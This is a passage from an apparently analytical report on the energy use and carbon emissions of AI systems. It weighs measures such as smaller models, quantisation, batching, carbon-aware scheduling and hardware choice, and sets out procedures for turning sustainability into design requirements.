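Accuracy within a factor of two is enough to distinguish a model with a 10-tonne footprint from one with a 1,000-tonne footprint, or to estimate the scale of a whole sector's emissions. Wang and colleagues, for example, estimated that training 5,227 popular open models emitted 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. But a factor of two is too imprecise for choosing between two similar models, as design teams often must.

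Location is a likely source of large errors. When Wang and colleagues cannot tell where a model was trained, they use a world average of 445 grams per kWh, nearly eight times the value for BLOOM's grid. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) reports that its method gave 220 tonnes for BLOOM instead of the expected 50 to 80, because the method assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Most of the paper's other estimates were close to published values. A developer could remove the location error by disclosing the region where the training took place.

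### Single experiments and long-term operation

Even an accurate measurement of one training run may not capture the footprint of a deployed system. Paz-Ruza and colleagues argue that researchers usually report the footprint of an experiment, in which a model learns from a fixed set of data and is then tested. In use, many systems constantly receive new data, so their operators retrain them repeatedly. A recommender, for example, has to learn about new films, and a fraud detector about new kinds of fraud.

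Their alternative is to feed the data in as a stream. The model makes a prediction for each new item and retrains each time the data set has grown by half, and its emissions add up throughout. If training emissions are proportional to the amount of data, each run emits two thirds as much as the next, so over a long series all the runs together emit about three times as much as the last. Metering only the last run would therefore miss about two thirds of the training emissions.

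Paz-Ruza and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine data sets, covering classification, numerical prediction, recommendation and anomaly detection. The conventional tests sometimes overestimated long-term emissions and sometimes underestimated them, with no consistent pattern that would allow a correction. For some models, emissions grew exponentially over time while performance barely improved. A team comparing models by a single experiment could therefore pick the one that emits more over the long term.

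These were small models, mostly decision-tree ensembles and small neural networks, on a single desktop-class machine. The researchers assumed that the models would be retrained each time the data grew by 50%, and a company that updates its model once a year would see a much smaller effect. Nobody has run an equivalent test for large language models. The closest equivalent to retraining them is training a successor, and developers report the successor's footprint, if at all, as that of a separate model.

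## Which design choices change the footprint, and by how much?

In software architecture, a tactic is a design decision that improves one quality of a system, such as its speed or security. *A Synthesis of Green Architectural Tactics for ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists 30 tactics for reducing the energy use of systems built on machine learning, in six groups ranging from data and algorithms to deployment and management. De Martino, Martínez-Fernández and Palomba (2026), in *Green Architectural Tactics in ML-enabled Systems*, used a language model to search the code of 205 open-source projects for these tactics and found nine more. Some of the tactics are ordinary good programming practice, such as using built-in library functions, which developers did in 202 of the projects. Developers chose a lightweight alternative to a heavier algorithm in only 82.

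The catalogue lists options for a design team but not how much each one saves. De Martino and colleagues did not measure energy, and the 2023 paper left the effectiveness of several tactics to later research. Other researchers have since measured many of the tactics, mostly in 2025 and 2026, and the results depend heavily on test conditions.

### Whether the task needs a large model

The earliest choice, what type of model to use, produces the widest range of footprints. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) used a real task from public administration, sorting 378 public statements about Germany's search for a nuclear waste site into 14 topics. They trained simple statistical classifiers on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. They gave the same test to language models with written instructions but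 no training examples (zero-shot use). Sorting the 189 test statements used between less than a milliwatt-hour and more than a kilowatt-hour. The most accurate system was a linear classifier that works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small pre-trained model produces to represent the meaning of a text.

The comparison favours the classifiers in one way, since they learned from labelled examples and the language models did not. Zschache and Hartwig concede that fine-tuning the language models, or training them further on examples of the task, might narrow the gap in accuracy. It would hardly narrow the energy gap, which is several orders of magnitude. Their method probably overstates the classifiers' energy use, because they had to estimate processor power from the chips' ratings. A more practical limit is that somebody has to label the examples, so an office with no sorted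 archive cannot use the simple classifiers straight away.

Where a team does need a language model, the model's size still affects the footprint. In the same test, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 used a seventh of the energy of the 72-billion-parameter version, and its accuracy was 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that energy per query varied 63-fold between models, far more than quality did. Large models clustered near the top for quality, while small ones ranged from the best in the benchmark to the worst. A team can therefore save a lot of energy with a small model, but it has to test candidates on its own task to find a good one.

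da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, tried to work out what such choices would add up to worldwide. For each of the most common AI tasks they picked the best-scoring model and a much smaller one with a similar score. In translation, for instance, a model with 738 million parameters scored 32.0 and one with 11 billion scored 32.1, at about four times the energy. They estimate that switching to the smaller models would have cut the energy AI uses by 27.8% in 2025, with savings of 1% to 98% depending on the task, and that always using the best model would have raised it by 111%. These are projections that rest on download counts and website visits as a stand-in for use, so the ranking of tasks is more trustworthy than the total.

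#### When the smaller model uses more

Comparisons of this kind count a single answer, but when an AI agent works on a long task, one mistake can spoil all of it. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, therefore compare models by the energy for each successfully completed task. If every step must succeed, and people repeat failed tasks until they work, then:

Energy per completed task = (energy per step × number of steps) ÷ (chance of getting a step right)^(number of steps)

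Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right, a large one gets 99%, and the large one uses ten times the energy per step. On a task of 20 steps the small model succeeds 36% of the time and the large one 82%, so the small model's advantage falls from tenfold to about fourfold. Setting the two expressions equal gives the length at which the advantage disappears:

Crossover length = ln(ratio of energy per step) ÷ ln(ratio of reliability per step)

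In this example that is ln(10) ÷ ln(0.99/0.95), or about 56 steps.

Siraj and Barbati checked the formula on 15 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, all running on one consumer graphics card. The easier of their two tasks was to keep the running total of an order. At 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used 0.39 kilojoules per completed task and the 27-billion one used 4.2. Over 100 steps, however, a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed nearly four times the energy of an 8-billion one. The harder task was to change a customer's orders with the right software command. The models made more errors on it, and the largest used the least energy per completed task beyond about 50 to 60 steps.

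The formula matched 72 of the 88 observed crossovers within the margin of error, but it was fitted and checked on the same runs. The set-up also lets every failed attempt run to its end. A system that detects an error early and stops would waste less electricity, which would move the crossover in favour of smaller models. An undetected error uses no extra electricity, but it leaves a customer with the wrong order.

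#### Reusing a trained model

Fine-tuning an existing model can use less energy than training one from scratch. In *Label-Efficient 3D Forest Mapping* (2025), a project that identifies individual trees in three-dimensional scans, training from scratch on four A100 GPUs took 0.58 kWh, while fine-tuning a pre-trained model to similar accuracy took 0.46 kWh, or 21% less. This 0.12 kWh saving excludes the energy used for pre-training, so there is a net saving only when many projects share the pre-trained model.

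For large language models the difference is greater, because full training processes so much more text. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) adapted existing models to legal work by continuing their training on specialist text. The whole project, including debugging, used 65,480 kWh, about 15% of the GPU electricity for BLOOM's final training run. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that few figures for fine-tuning have been reported, but they all show it using far less energy than full training.

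### Training

The energy for one training run grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network and the amount of data that passes through it, so a team can save energy by shrinking the network, shortening or thinning out the data, or making fewer passes. Rajput, Saad and Sharma (2025), in *Tu(r)ning AI Green*, tested 22 such measures one at a time. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, to spot security flaws in 217,000 samples of program code, and ran each variant three times on the same GPU. The unmodified run used 0.512 kWh and reached an F1 score of 0.994. F1 combines the share of flaws the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and 1 is perfect.

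Removing layers from ModernBERT saved the most energy with almost no change in F1. Removing 4 of its 22 layers saved 15%, removing 12 saved 49% and removing 20 saved about 85%, and F1 never changed by more than about 0.1%. The full model was therefore far larger than this task needed. This supports trying a smaller network, but it doesn't show how much pruning would lower F1 on a harder task. Shortening the input text saved 47% and lowered F1 by 0.4%. LoRA, which keeps the original network fixed and trains only small add-on modules, saved 84% but lowered F1 by 4%. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how serious a missed security flaw would be.

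Some measures raised energy use. Capping the GPU's power at 100 watts increased it by 27%, because the run took more than twice as long and the machine kept drawing its base load. Gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, increased energy use by 31%. Developers use it to fit a model onto a chip with too little memory, but a team that assumes using less memory means using less energy could easily adopt it by mistake.

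Most projects train a model many times, because developers usually find good hyperparameters by trying combinations. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) and the number of epochs (passes through the whole data set). For BLOOM, trial runs emitted more than the final run. *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (2026) found that energy use correlated strongly with the number of epochs, as expected, and more weakly with the learning rate, which had more influence on how well the model performed. The last few epochs are the obvious place to look for savings, because they use as much energy as the first and often improve the model less.

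Early stopping applies the same idea to the search. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes a version that pauses all candidates at set points, predicts how well each will end up and drops the least promising share. Suppose a team trains 16 candidates for the first quarter of a full run, the most promising eight for the second quarter and the most promising four to the end. Together these use as much energy as eight full runs, half of what training all 16 to the end would use. The method may drop a candidate that starts slowly but would have finished best, so the saving depends on how well early results predict late ones.

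When each run uses fewer resources, a team may also be tempted to do more of them. Garrab, Boughriou and Ben Sassi (2026) point out in *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* that aggressive compression or repeated searches for an efficient architecture may lower the emissions of one training run while increasing the number of experiments and wearing out hardware sooner. To know whether a search reduced emissions overall, a team has to count the emissions from all of its runs.

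### The form of the model

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16 or 32, so the model takes up less memory and the chip can do more calculations per second. It is one of the most widely recommended measures for reducing the footprint, but two careful studies from January 2026 show that it can increase the footprint instead.

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, separated the two phases of an answer. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, and then writes one token at a time, which mostly means fetching data from memory. On an Nvidia H100, lowering the precision from 32 bits cut the energy for reading the prompt by up to a factor of four in the larger models. But writing with an 8-bit format often used two to three times as much energy as with 32 bits, because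 the software had to unpack the compressed numbers at every step and the chip spent much of its time waiting while drawing about 120 watts.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models that developers had released in an 8-bit format against 16-bit versions, using the kind of software that commercial services run. The result depended on the batch size, the number of requests that the chip handles together.

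| Requests handled together | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

Both studies suggest that using fewer digits saves energy only when arithmetic limits the chip. A popular service with many simultaneous users should save a modest amount, whereas a small office server that answers one question at a time may use more electricity after quantisation. The office may still have to quantise because the model may not otherwise fit on its hardware.

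A mixture-of-experts model divides its network into parts and activates only some of them for each token. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen 3 models of nearly equal total size on the same reasoning task. The mixture-of-experts model, with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active at a time, used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. But the inactive parts still occupy memory. A larger version, with 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters active, used more energy than the ordinary model because it needed more GPUs.

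Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model saves energy because of its size, but it can also inherit behavior that uses more energy. Zschache and Hartwig tested several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The distilled models do the same, and they used more energy on the sorting task than ordinary language models and were less accurate.

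### Serving the answers

A GPU draws considerable power whether it handles one request or a hundred, so batching spreads a largely fixed energy use across more users. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Each user waits longer for each word, because the chip has more to do in every round, so a provider that promises very fast answers has to use smaller batches and gives up part of the saving.

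Delavande and colleagues report a larger effect, but from a less efficient starting point. With a basic program that handled requests one after another, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters used 0.12 Wh per request. A server that continually adds new requests to the current batch cut this to 0.0096 Wh, a 12.5-fold reduction. When requests arrived at regular half-second intervals, the figure fell to 0.0011 Wh, about a hundredth of the original. This last figure probably leaves out the power drawn between requests, since a chip that draws 120 watts while idle uses 60 joules, or 0.017 Wh, in half a second, which is 15 times the energy reported per request. The 12.5-fold reduction is therefore safer to quote. Even that saving is available only to operators who were not already batching requests, which probably includes few commercial providers.

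Caching stores the results of earlier calculations for reuse. If a thousand users' prompts begin with the same long instructions, the server can process those instructions once and start each answer from the stored result. The gain depends on how much the prompts have in common, and it applies only to the reading phase.

The writing phase uses most of the energy in a typical answer, so output length is one of the strongest influences on the footprint. Chung and colleagues compared ordinary conversation with problem-solving tasks for which the models reasoned at length. Conversation averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules per answer, while problem-solving averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules, about 25 times the energy for 10 times the text. Longer answers take up more memory, so fewer fit into a batch and each token takes more energy. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters used 95 joules per answer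 in conversation and 2,192 in problem-solving.

The 25-fold gap comes from two different sets of questions, so it does not measure the effect of switching on reasoning for the same question. *MÖVE* compared models of similar size on the same tasks and found a substantial overhead for reasoning models, but its tasks may have been too easy to need reasoning. A team can reasonably switch extended reasoning off by default for simple tasks and keep it for tasks where a test shows a gain.

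The energy needed to generate images and video depends on settings such as resolution, clip length and the number of rounds, much as the energy for text depends on the number of tokens. An image generator refines a picture over many rounds, and Chung and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy over 50 rounds than one with 8.1 billion parameters used over 28. Generating a single video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules. The upper figure is about 0.32 kWh, as much as 6,300 of the average chat answers above. Users and product designers can often change these settings, so they can save energy without switching models.

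Routing sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Siraj and Barbati summarise a 2026 study in which a router divided 500 business prompts between a cheaper and a stronger model. The routed system answered 94.4% of them adequately, against 94.6% when the stronger model answered everything, and cost 37.4% less. Prices follow energy use only loosely, so the energy saving may differ. For agents, routing each step by how difficult it looks is also risky because errors accumulate, and a mistake on a step that looks easy can ruin the whole task.

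### Place, time and hardware

Every measure so far reduces electricity use. The choice of where and when to run a system instead changes the emissions from each kilowatt-hour, and it can have as large an effect as any engineering measure. Berget AI calculated that the same request causes 8.5 times as many emissions in Texas as in Sweden. Kim and colleagues note that carbon intensity also varies with time, as the mix of power stations changes. Carbon-aware scheduling moves work that can wait to cleaner hours. For example, if a grid emits 200 grams per kWh at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and 500 in the evening, a 1,000 kWh training job emits 300 kg less if it runs at midday.

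Scheduling work for hours when electricity is cleaner could cut emissions most for training and other jobs with no one waiting for the result. But if chips sit idle in the evening until solar power returns, the operator needs more of them to do the same work, and the emissions from making them are spread over fewer hours of use. On a clean grid, where manufacturing already accounts for most of the footprint, this delay could easily raise total emissions.

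Improving cooling can save less electricity than batching or using a smaller model. A site with a PUE of 1.2 would cut its consumption by only a sixth if it eliminated its entire overhead. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity but more water, so a low PUE may put more strain on the local water supply. The planned data centres in Aragón showed this conflict. Carbon-aware scheduling can worsen it by moving work to midday, when solar power is most plentiful but evaporative cooling needs the most water. Rojahn and Grum therefore want placement decisions to consider the water intensity of cooling as well as the regional energy mix.

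#### Newer chips against longer use

Newer chips usually do more work per joule. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100 at equal response speeds. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons for language models, with a median reduction of 35%, though in one case it used 53% more. The median reduction was 15% for images and only 4% for video. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a larger fall in energy per token, from between 3 and 4 joules for a 65-billion-parameter model on V100 chips to 0.39 joules for a 70-billion-parameter successor on H100s at 8-bit precision. Because the chip, the model and the precision all changed, that comparison cannot show how much the chip contributed.

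Newer chips lose their energy advantage when the work uses too little of their capacity. Zschache and Hartwig ran the same models on H100s and on the older V100 and A30. For their classification task, in which a model writes a single word, the older chips used less energy. The H100 used less only for the models that reason at length.

A rough calculation shows how long a more efficient GPU must run before its energy savings offset the emissions from making it. An H100 running continuously at its rated 700 watts uses about 6,100 kWh a year, so a new chip that does the same work with 35% less energy saves about 2,100 kWh a year. Berget AI assumes that making a GPU emits 1,000 kg. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, the savings offset this in about 14 months. On a grid as clean as BLOOM's, at 57 grams, that takes more than eight years, longer than the six-year hardware life that the BLOOM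 study assumed.

This is pessimistic because one B200 can replace more than one H100, and optimistic because few chips run at full power all year. Even so, an operator on a dirty grid should replace hardware sooner, and one with clean power should keep it longer or move it to lighter work, such as the sorting task, for which old chips are better.

### Why the savings do not multiply

Rajput and colleagues tested several combinations of measures as well as single ones, so we can check whether the savings multiply. If they do, two measures that each halve energy use should together cut it to a quarter.

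| Bundle (fine-tuning ModernBERT) | Expected from multiplying the single effects | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled code, 16-bit numbers | −51% | −46% |
| 12 layers removed, shorter text, compiled code | −83% | −81% |
| LoRA, 16-bit numbers, gradient checkpointing, faster inference software | −85% | −87% |
| Faster attention routine, quicker data transfer, optimiser change | −42% from the first two alone | −31% |
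| 16-bit numbers, gradient checkpointing, gradient accumulation | +4% from the first two alone | +34% |

Savings from measures that act on different things come close to multiplying. For example, removing layers reduces the number of calculations, and compiling makes the remaining ones faster. Savings overlap when measures relieve the same bottleneck, which probably explains why compiled code and 16-bit numbers together saved less than expected. Training with 16-bit numbers saved 20% by itself, yet the last bundle, which included it, used a third more energy than the unmodified run and also more than gradient checkpointing alone.

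In the third row, LoRA alone saved 84%, so the three other measures together added almost nothing, and a developer could have left them out. Rajput and colleagues' best configuration used 94.6% less than the baseline and lost 4% of F1, the same as LoRA alone. That figure comes from one small model, one data set and one graphics card, so a team that wants to combine measures has to test the combination itself.

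Multiplying figures from different studies is even less safe, because each study has its own baseline. Chung and colleagues measured the advantage of mixture-of-experts models with each model at its most efficient batch size, so multiplying their figure by a separate gain from batching would count that gain twice.

### Who can make which choice

A model's developer controls most of these choices, and a company that runs an open model on its own or rented machines controls many of them. A company that sends requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Google controls few, but these include the choice of model and the length of the answer, which have two of the largest effects on the footprint.

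| Choice | Model's developer | Company running an open model | Company calling a provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method or large model | Decides which sizes to release | Yes | Yes |
| Training data, network size, hyperparameter search | Yes | For fine-tuning only | Rarely |
| Quantisation, pruning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | By picking a model | By picking a model, if the provider discloses it |
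| Batching, caching, choice of chip | If it also serves the model | Yes | Mostly no |
| Region and time | Yes | Yes | If the provider offers a choice of region; time for work that can wait |
| Prompt length, answer length, reasoning | Sets the defaults | Yes | Yes |

In *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*, Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026) tested changes a company can make to an AI system without changing its model. They worked with the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy that has a chatbot for its internal documents. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a database for passages related to the question and gives both to a language model. The researchers kept the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and changed the parts around it in nine configurations, over more than 200 hours of trials.

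Guo and colleagues found that some changes to a chatbot that searches a database cut its energy use by up to 60%. Two changes saved substantial energy with no loss of accuracy. One was a stricter threshold for how closely a passage must match the question, so the model has less text to read. The other was a smaller embedding model for the search. Faster ways of indexing the database also saved energy, but accuracy fell by up to 30%, which would make the chatbot useless for most purposes. They also tested caching, but it is not among the four techniques listed in their summary of significant savings.

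They could choose between these because they had the whole system on a laboratory machine with power sensors. A company that calls a provider's model sees a bill and a response time. Zschache and Hartwig found that running time tracks energy almost linearly on a fixed set of GPUs, so a company with its own machines can roughly estimate energy use from running time. But a remote service's response time also includes queues and network delays, and its hardware may change without notice. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* found that the energy effect of shortening prompts depends on the provider.

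*Balancing Progress and Responsibility* (Nalini Pradeep Kumar, Bogner and colleagues, 2024) describes how these trade-offs look to a company without such measurements, a Dutch bank with more than 10,000 employees that was trying to bring sustainability into its software development. The researchers reviewed 151 papers on the benefits and costs of AI and interviewed six practitioners, three from the bank and three consultants. The interviewees mentioned environmental costs more often than any other kind, and four of the six named higher energy consumption. They hoped AI would, for example, find leaner software designs or shift work to hours with more green power. One engineer at the bank expected a saving because analysts would spend less time at their computers.

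Nalini Pradeep Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether that saving would exceed the energy the AI used. The bank had more than 140 software architects who regularly made design decisions that affect sustainability, but no documentation or framework for quantifying the costs.

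## How does a development team put the principle into its work?

A development team, like those at the Dutch bank, can agree that its AI system should be sustainable and still have no criterion for choosing between two models or blocking a release. Engineers already turn vague goals such as "fast" and "secure" into requirements they can check, and much of that method also works for sustainability.

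### From a principle to a requirement

A functional requirement states what software must do, such as sort customers' messages by topic, and a non-functional requirement states how well it must do it, such as within half a second. *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers came to treat sustainability as a non-functional requirement. A team that does so has to weigh sustainability against speed, cost and security throughout a project, whereas AI developers often measure it only after the system is built.

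The Karlskrona Manifesto, written by software researchers, is the best-known statement of this idea. It divides sustainability into environmental, social, economic, individual and technical dimensions, each with short-term and long-term effects. Other researchers then tried to make the idea usable. Calero and colleagues proposed adding sustainability to ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard on software quality. Oyedeji and colleagues compiled a Sustainability Design Catalogue, which offers guidelines for writing sustainability requirements during design. Lago's Decision Maps link sustainability concerns to design decisions so that a team can measure and trace them. De Martino and colleagues consider the earlier requirements research largely conceptual and cite literature reviews that found it had not yet influenced official standards.

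An AI team still has to supply the numbers. A requirement that others can check needs at least the five parts in this table, which uses an invented example of a service that sorts messages.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Watt-hours per sorted message, measured on the live servers, with idle time and cooling included |
| Limit | 0.05 Wh, averaged over a month |
| Responsible person | The product manager |
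| Point of decision | A review before the team commits to a model, and another before release |
| Record | A page in the design file with the options, the figures and the reason for the choice |

If the metric is loosely defined, a team can meet almost any limit by leaving things out of the count. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt, for example, fell by more than half under a narrower count. Without a limit, the team has no reason to act on the metric. The review also has to come before training.

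The type of limit a team chooses also determines which meaning of sustainability it has adopted. A cap of 0.05 Wh per message is an efficiency requirement, and the service still meets it if the number of messages doubles. A budget of 500 kWh a month allows the same energy per message at 10 million messages, but the team has to make a new decision when use grows.

### The sustainability impact assessment as a procedure

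Few teams know in advance what a reasonable limit would be. Hacker's sustainability impact assessment avoids the problem by comparing the available options with each other. He wants the law to make it compulsory, but nothing stops a team from doing it voluntarily. As a working procedure it has four steps:

1. List the designs that are reasonably available, such as a simple statistical model, a pre-trained model and a new model trained from scratch.
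2. Estimate how well each performs and how large its climate footprint would be.
3. Where two designs perform similarly, choose the one with the smaller footprint.
4. Record the options, the estimates and the reasons, so that somebody outside the team can check the choice.

Hacker borrows the test of reasonable availability from product liability law, where courts may ask whether the maker of a defective product could have used a safer design. Cost and utility both count, so a small firm need not consider a model it could never afford. The test keeps the list of alternatives short, but it also lets a team easily leave out an inconvenient option. In a liability case, the injured party can argue for an alternative that the manufacturer ignored, but in an impact assessment nobody challenges the developer's list unless somebody reviews it.

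Hacker would have deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, repeat the comparison for each application. This makes sense because the developer of a general model can't know whether its customers will use it to draft contracts or sort mail. The deployer knows the task but often lacks the energy figures. Hacker responds that tools for approximate measurement already exist. Many, including CodeCarbon, need access to the machine that runs the model. EcoLogits estimates the impact of requests to a provider's model without that access, but AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, a 2024 specification from the French standards body, warns that EcoLogits relies on many assumptions because providers disclose so little.

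### A worked example

Suppose a company receives 10 million customer messages a month and wants software to sort them by topic. In this invented example, a small model uses 0.01 Wh per message and sorts 91% of them correctly, while a large one uses 0.5 Wh and sorts 93% correctly.

| Per month | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 kWh | 5,000 kWh | 4,900 kWh |
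| Emissions at 400 g per kWh | 40 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,960 kg |
| Wrongly sorted messages | 900,000 | 700,000 | 200,000 |

The footprints are easy to rank because outside estimates of training emissions are accurate to within about a factor of two, and an error of that size can't reverse a fifty-fold gap. The third step is harder because Hacker sets no margin for what counts as "similar". The small model is only two percentage points less accurate than the large one, but it makes 29% more errors.

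Dividing 4,900 kWh by 200,000 errors gives 24.5 Wh for each error avoided, about what a 50-watt office computer uses in half an hour. If a clerk can redirect a message in one minute, correcting the errors takes far less electricity than preventing them. But preventing them costs far less money. The corrections take about 3,300 hours of work a month, or €100,000 at €30 an hour, while the extra electricity costs €980 at €0.20 per kWh. Someone with an energy target could therefore honestly call the two models similar, while the head of customer service could honestly disagree. The customers whose messages go to the wrong desk usually have no say in the choice.

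It's better to set the margin before anyone sees the results, because a team that picks it afterwards can justify the large model by choosing one point or the small model by choosing three. The team also needs a big enough test. If it tests each model on a separate sample of 1,000 messages, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about 2.4 points in either direction, which is more than the gap itself.

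AFNOR suggests a different question, which I think is a better one. A project's statement of needs should include an accuracy target only if the team can explain, from the actual use, why it couldn't accept a lower one. If staff will check doubtful results anyway, the team should explain why that checking can't be the normal way of working. In the example, the team would have to say what accuracy the mailroom needs. At 90%, both models qualify and the team chooses the small one, however large the gap between them. At 92%, the small model fails. Someone can still choose the threshold to get the result they want, but they have to give a reason in writing.

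#### More options and a full year

The comparison can identify the best option only if that option is on the list. The company could send the large model only the tenth of messages that are hardest for the small one. That would use 600 kWh a month: 100 for the small model to read everything and 500 for the large one to read a million messages. Suppose this removes 150,000 of the 200,000 extra errors. Each of those corrections takes 3.3 Wh, whereas removing the last 50,000 by using the large model for everything takes 88 Wh each. The list should also include an online form on which customers choose the topic themselves, since that might make the AI system unnecessary.

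A month of use also leaves out training. AFNOR proposes a yearly calculation for an AI system:

Yearly impact = *ax* + *b* + *cy*

Here *a* is the impact of one request, *x* is the number of requests in a year, *b* is the fixed impact, including initial training, *c* is the impact of one retraining, and *y* is the number of retrainings. Failed training runs count as well. Suppose the small model takes 300 kWh to train on the company's old messages and 100 kWh for each monthly update. Its yearly total is 1,200 kWh for requests, 300 kWh for training and 1,200 kWh for updates, or 2,700 kWh. The large model, used as the provider delivers it, takes 60,000 kWh. Including training and updates reduces the difference between the models from 50-fold to 22-fold.

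Below about 3 million messages a year, the large model uses less electricity, not counting the provider's own training. The small model saves 0.49 Wh per message but uses a fixed 1,500 kWh a year. The record should therefore include the expected volume. AFNOR has teams monitor such conditions after launch and reconsider the system when one no longer holds, even if that means switching it off.

### Ready-made instruments

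A team does not have to write all this from scratch, because several organisations have published checklists, specifications and toolkits. These differ most in how much they call for beyond measurement.

#### Whether to build the system

The *General framework for frugal AI* (2024) is a short English guide to the AFNOR specification from Ecolab, the French environment ministry's innovation unit. A "frugal" AI service must meet three conditions. Someone must have shown that the task needs AI and that a less energy-intensive solution would not do. The producer, provider and client must all follow good practices. The uses must aim to stay within planetary boundaries, the limits that scientists have proposed for global systems such as climate and fresh water. Frugality is close to sufficiency, since it can mean accepting lower performance.

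A team can check the first condition by comparing options. The last condition is much harder to apply, because a company can't work out from a limit for the whole planet how much a mail-sorting service may use. AFNOR also states that an environmental assessment can only compare two systems, not judge one in absolute terms. AFNOR takes no position in the specification on the usefulness of services in fields such as health or security, and it leaves out social and ethical questions.

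*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar starting point for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Its toolkit, HEAT, has teams define the problem, record how well existing methods perform and explain what AI would add, before they describe the system's intended use. It includes real cases in which developers stopped, such as a company that decided not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The toolkit later covers carbon footprints and life-cycle assessment. One optional exercise has the team redesign its product with the environment as an imaginary user. This may help people notice effects they had overlooked, but it doesn't produce a figure that anyone can check.

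#### Metrics and limits

AlgorithmWatch's *Step by Step Towards Sustainable AI* (2023) turns the broad criteria of Rohde and colleagues into checklists for planning, data, development and implementation. At the planning stage, the team defines how well the model needs to perform, a resource budget, metrics for energy efficiency and a way to spot failing experiments early. These are the right items to settle first, because a budget set before development can still stop a wasteful search. But AlgorithmWatch gives no figures for the budget, so a team could complete the checklist with a budget too large to affect its work.

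The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024), from the University of Bonn, uses its own numerical limits for emissions to sort systems into risk classes modelled on those of the AI Act.

| Class | Emissions during development | Emissions per use |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 to 50 kg | Below 50 g |
| Limited | 50 to 250 kg | Below 100 g |
| High | 250 to 50,000 kg | Below 200 g |
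| Unacceptable | Above 50 tonnes in a single month of training or use | No separate limit |

These limits lead to odd results. Corrêa and Mönig based the per-use limit on EU limits for car emissions per kilometre, which have no clear connection to a model's answer. One reply from Mistral AI's assistant emits 1.14 g, about 1/44 of the strictest limit. Yet 44 million such replies in a month would exceed 50 tonnes and put the service in the "unacceptable" class, where the only requirement is to shut the system down. BLOOM's final training run emitted 50.5 tonnes over 118 days and fits neither of the top two classes, because it exceeds the development limit for "high" but not the monthly limit for "unacceptable".

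The catalogue wouldn't help much with the mail-sorting decision either. On a grid that emits 400 g per kWh, even the large model emits only 0.2 g per message and 2 tonnes a month, so the limits on use don't distinguish it from the small one. Fixed limits may suit a certifier who wants to catch extreme cases, but they are too coarse for choosing between designs.

Energy labels, by contrast, rank models without setting a limit on energy use. A team can use the AI Energy Score's stars to draw up a shortlist, but it still has to test the models' accuracy on its own messages. The Spanish GAISSA project runs a labelling site for models and offers a calculator, which De Martino and colleagues list among the tools that estimate how much money a greener design would save and how soon it would pay for itself. In the mail-sorting example, a calculation limited to the electricity bill would show a saving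 of €980 a month but leave out the €100,000 of extra staff time.

#### Good practices chosen by vote

The AFNOR specification contains 31 good practices, ranging from reusing trained models to setting criteria for when retraining is justified. The working group behind them, with 83 participants from 60 organisations, had no measurements to rank the practices by, so the participants voted on how much each would save and how much effort it would take. They ranked building frugality into every project first for savings, followed by training the people involved and considering alternatives to AI.

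AFNOR acknowledges that the lack of measurements is a weakness and that its list of practices doesn't account for rebound effects. The group's expertise is still useful, especially on management questions that can't be tested on a GPU. On technical matters, measurements should take precedence. For example, the voters rated the saving from model compression, which includes quantisation, as moderate, but Chung and colleagues later found that 8-bit models can use more energy than 16-bit ones when batches are small.

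#### Who decides, and what they write down

AFNOR is most specific about how to manage a project. Teams should track environmental impact alongside cost, quality and deadlines, and can set a CO2 budget that the project must not exceed. An organisation can also require every new project to retire an existing application of comparable impact. That rule would limit the organisation's total emissions, which a cap on each use can't do. AFNOR also lists likely obstacles, including the difficulty of involving executives and their preference for short-term financial goals.

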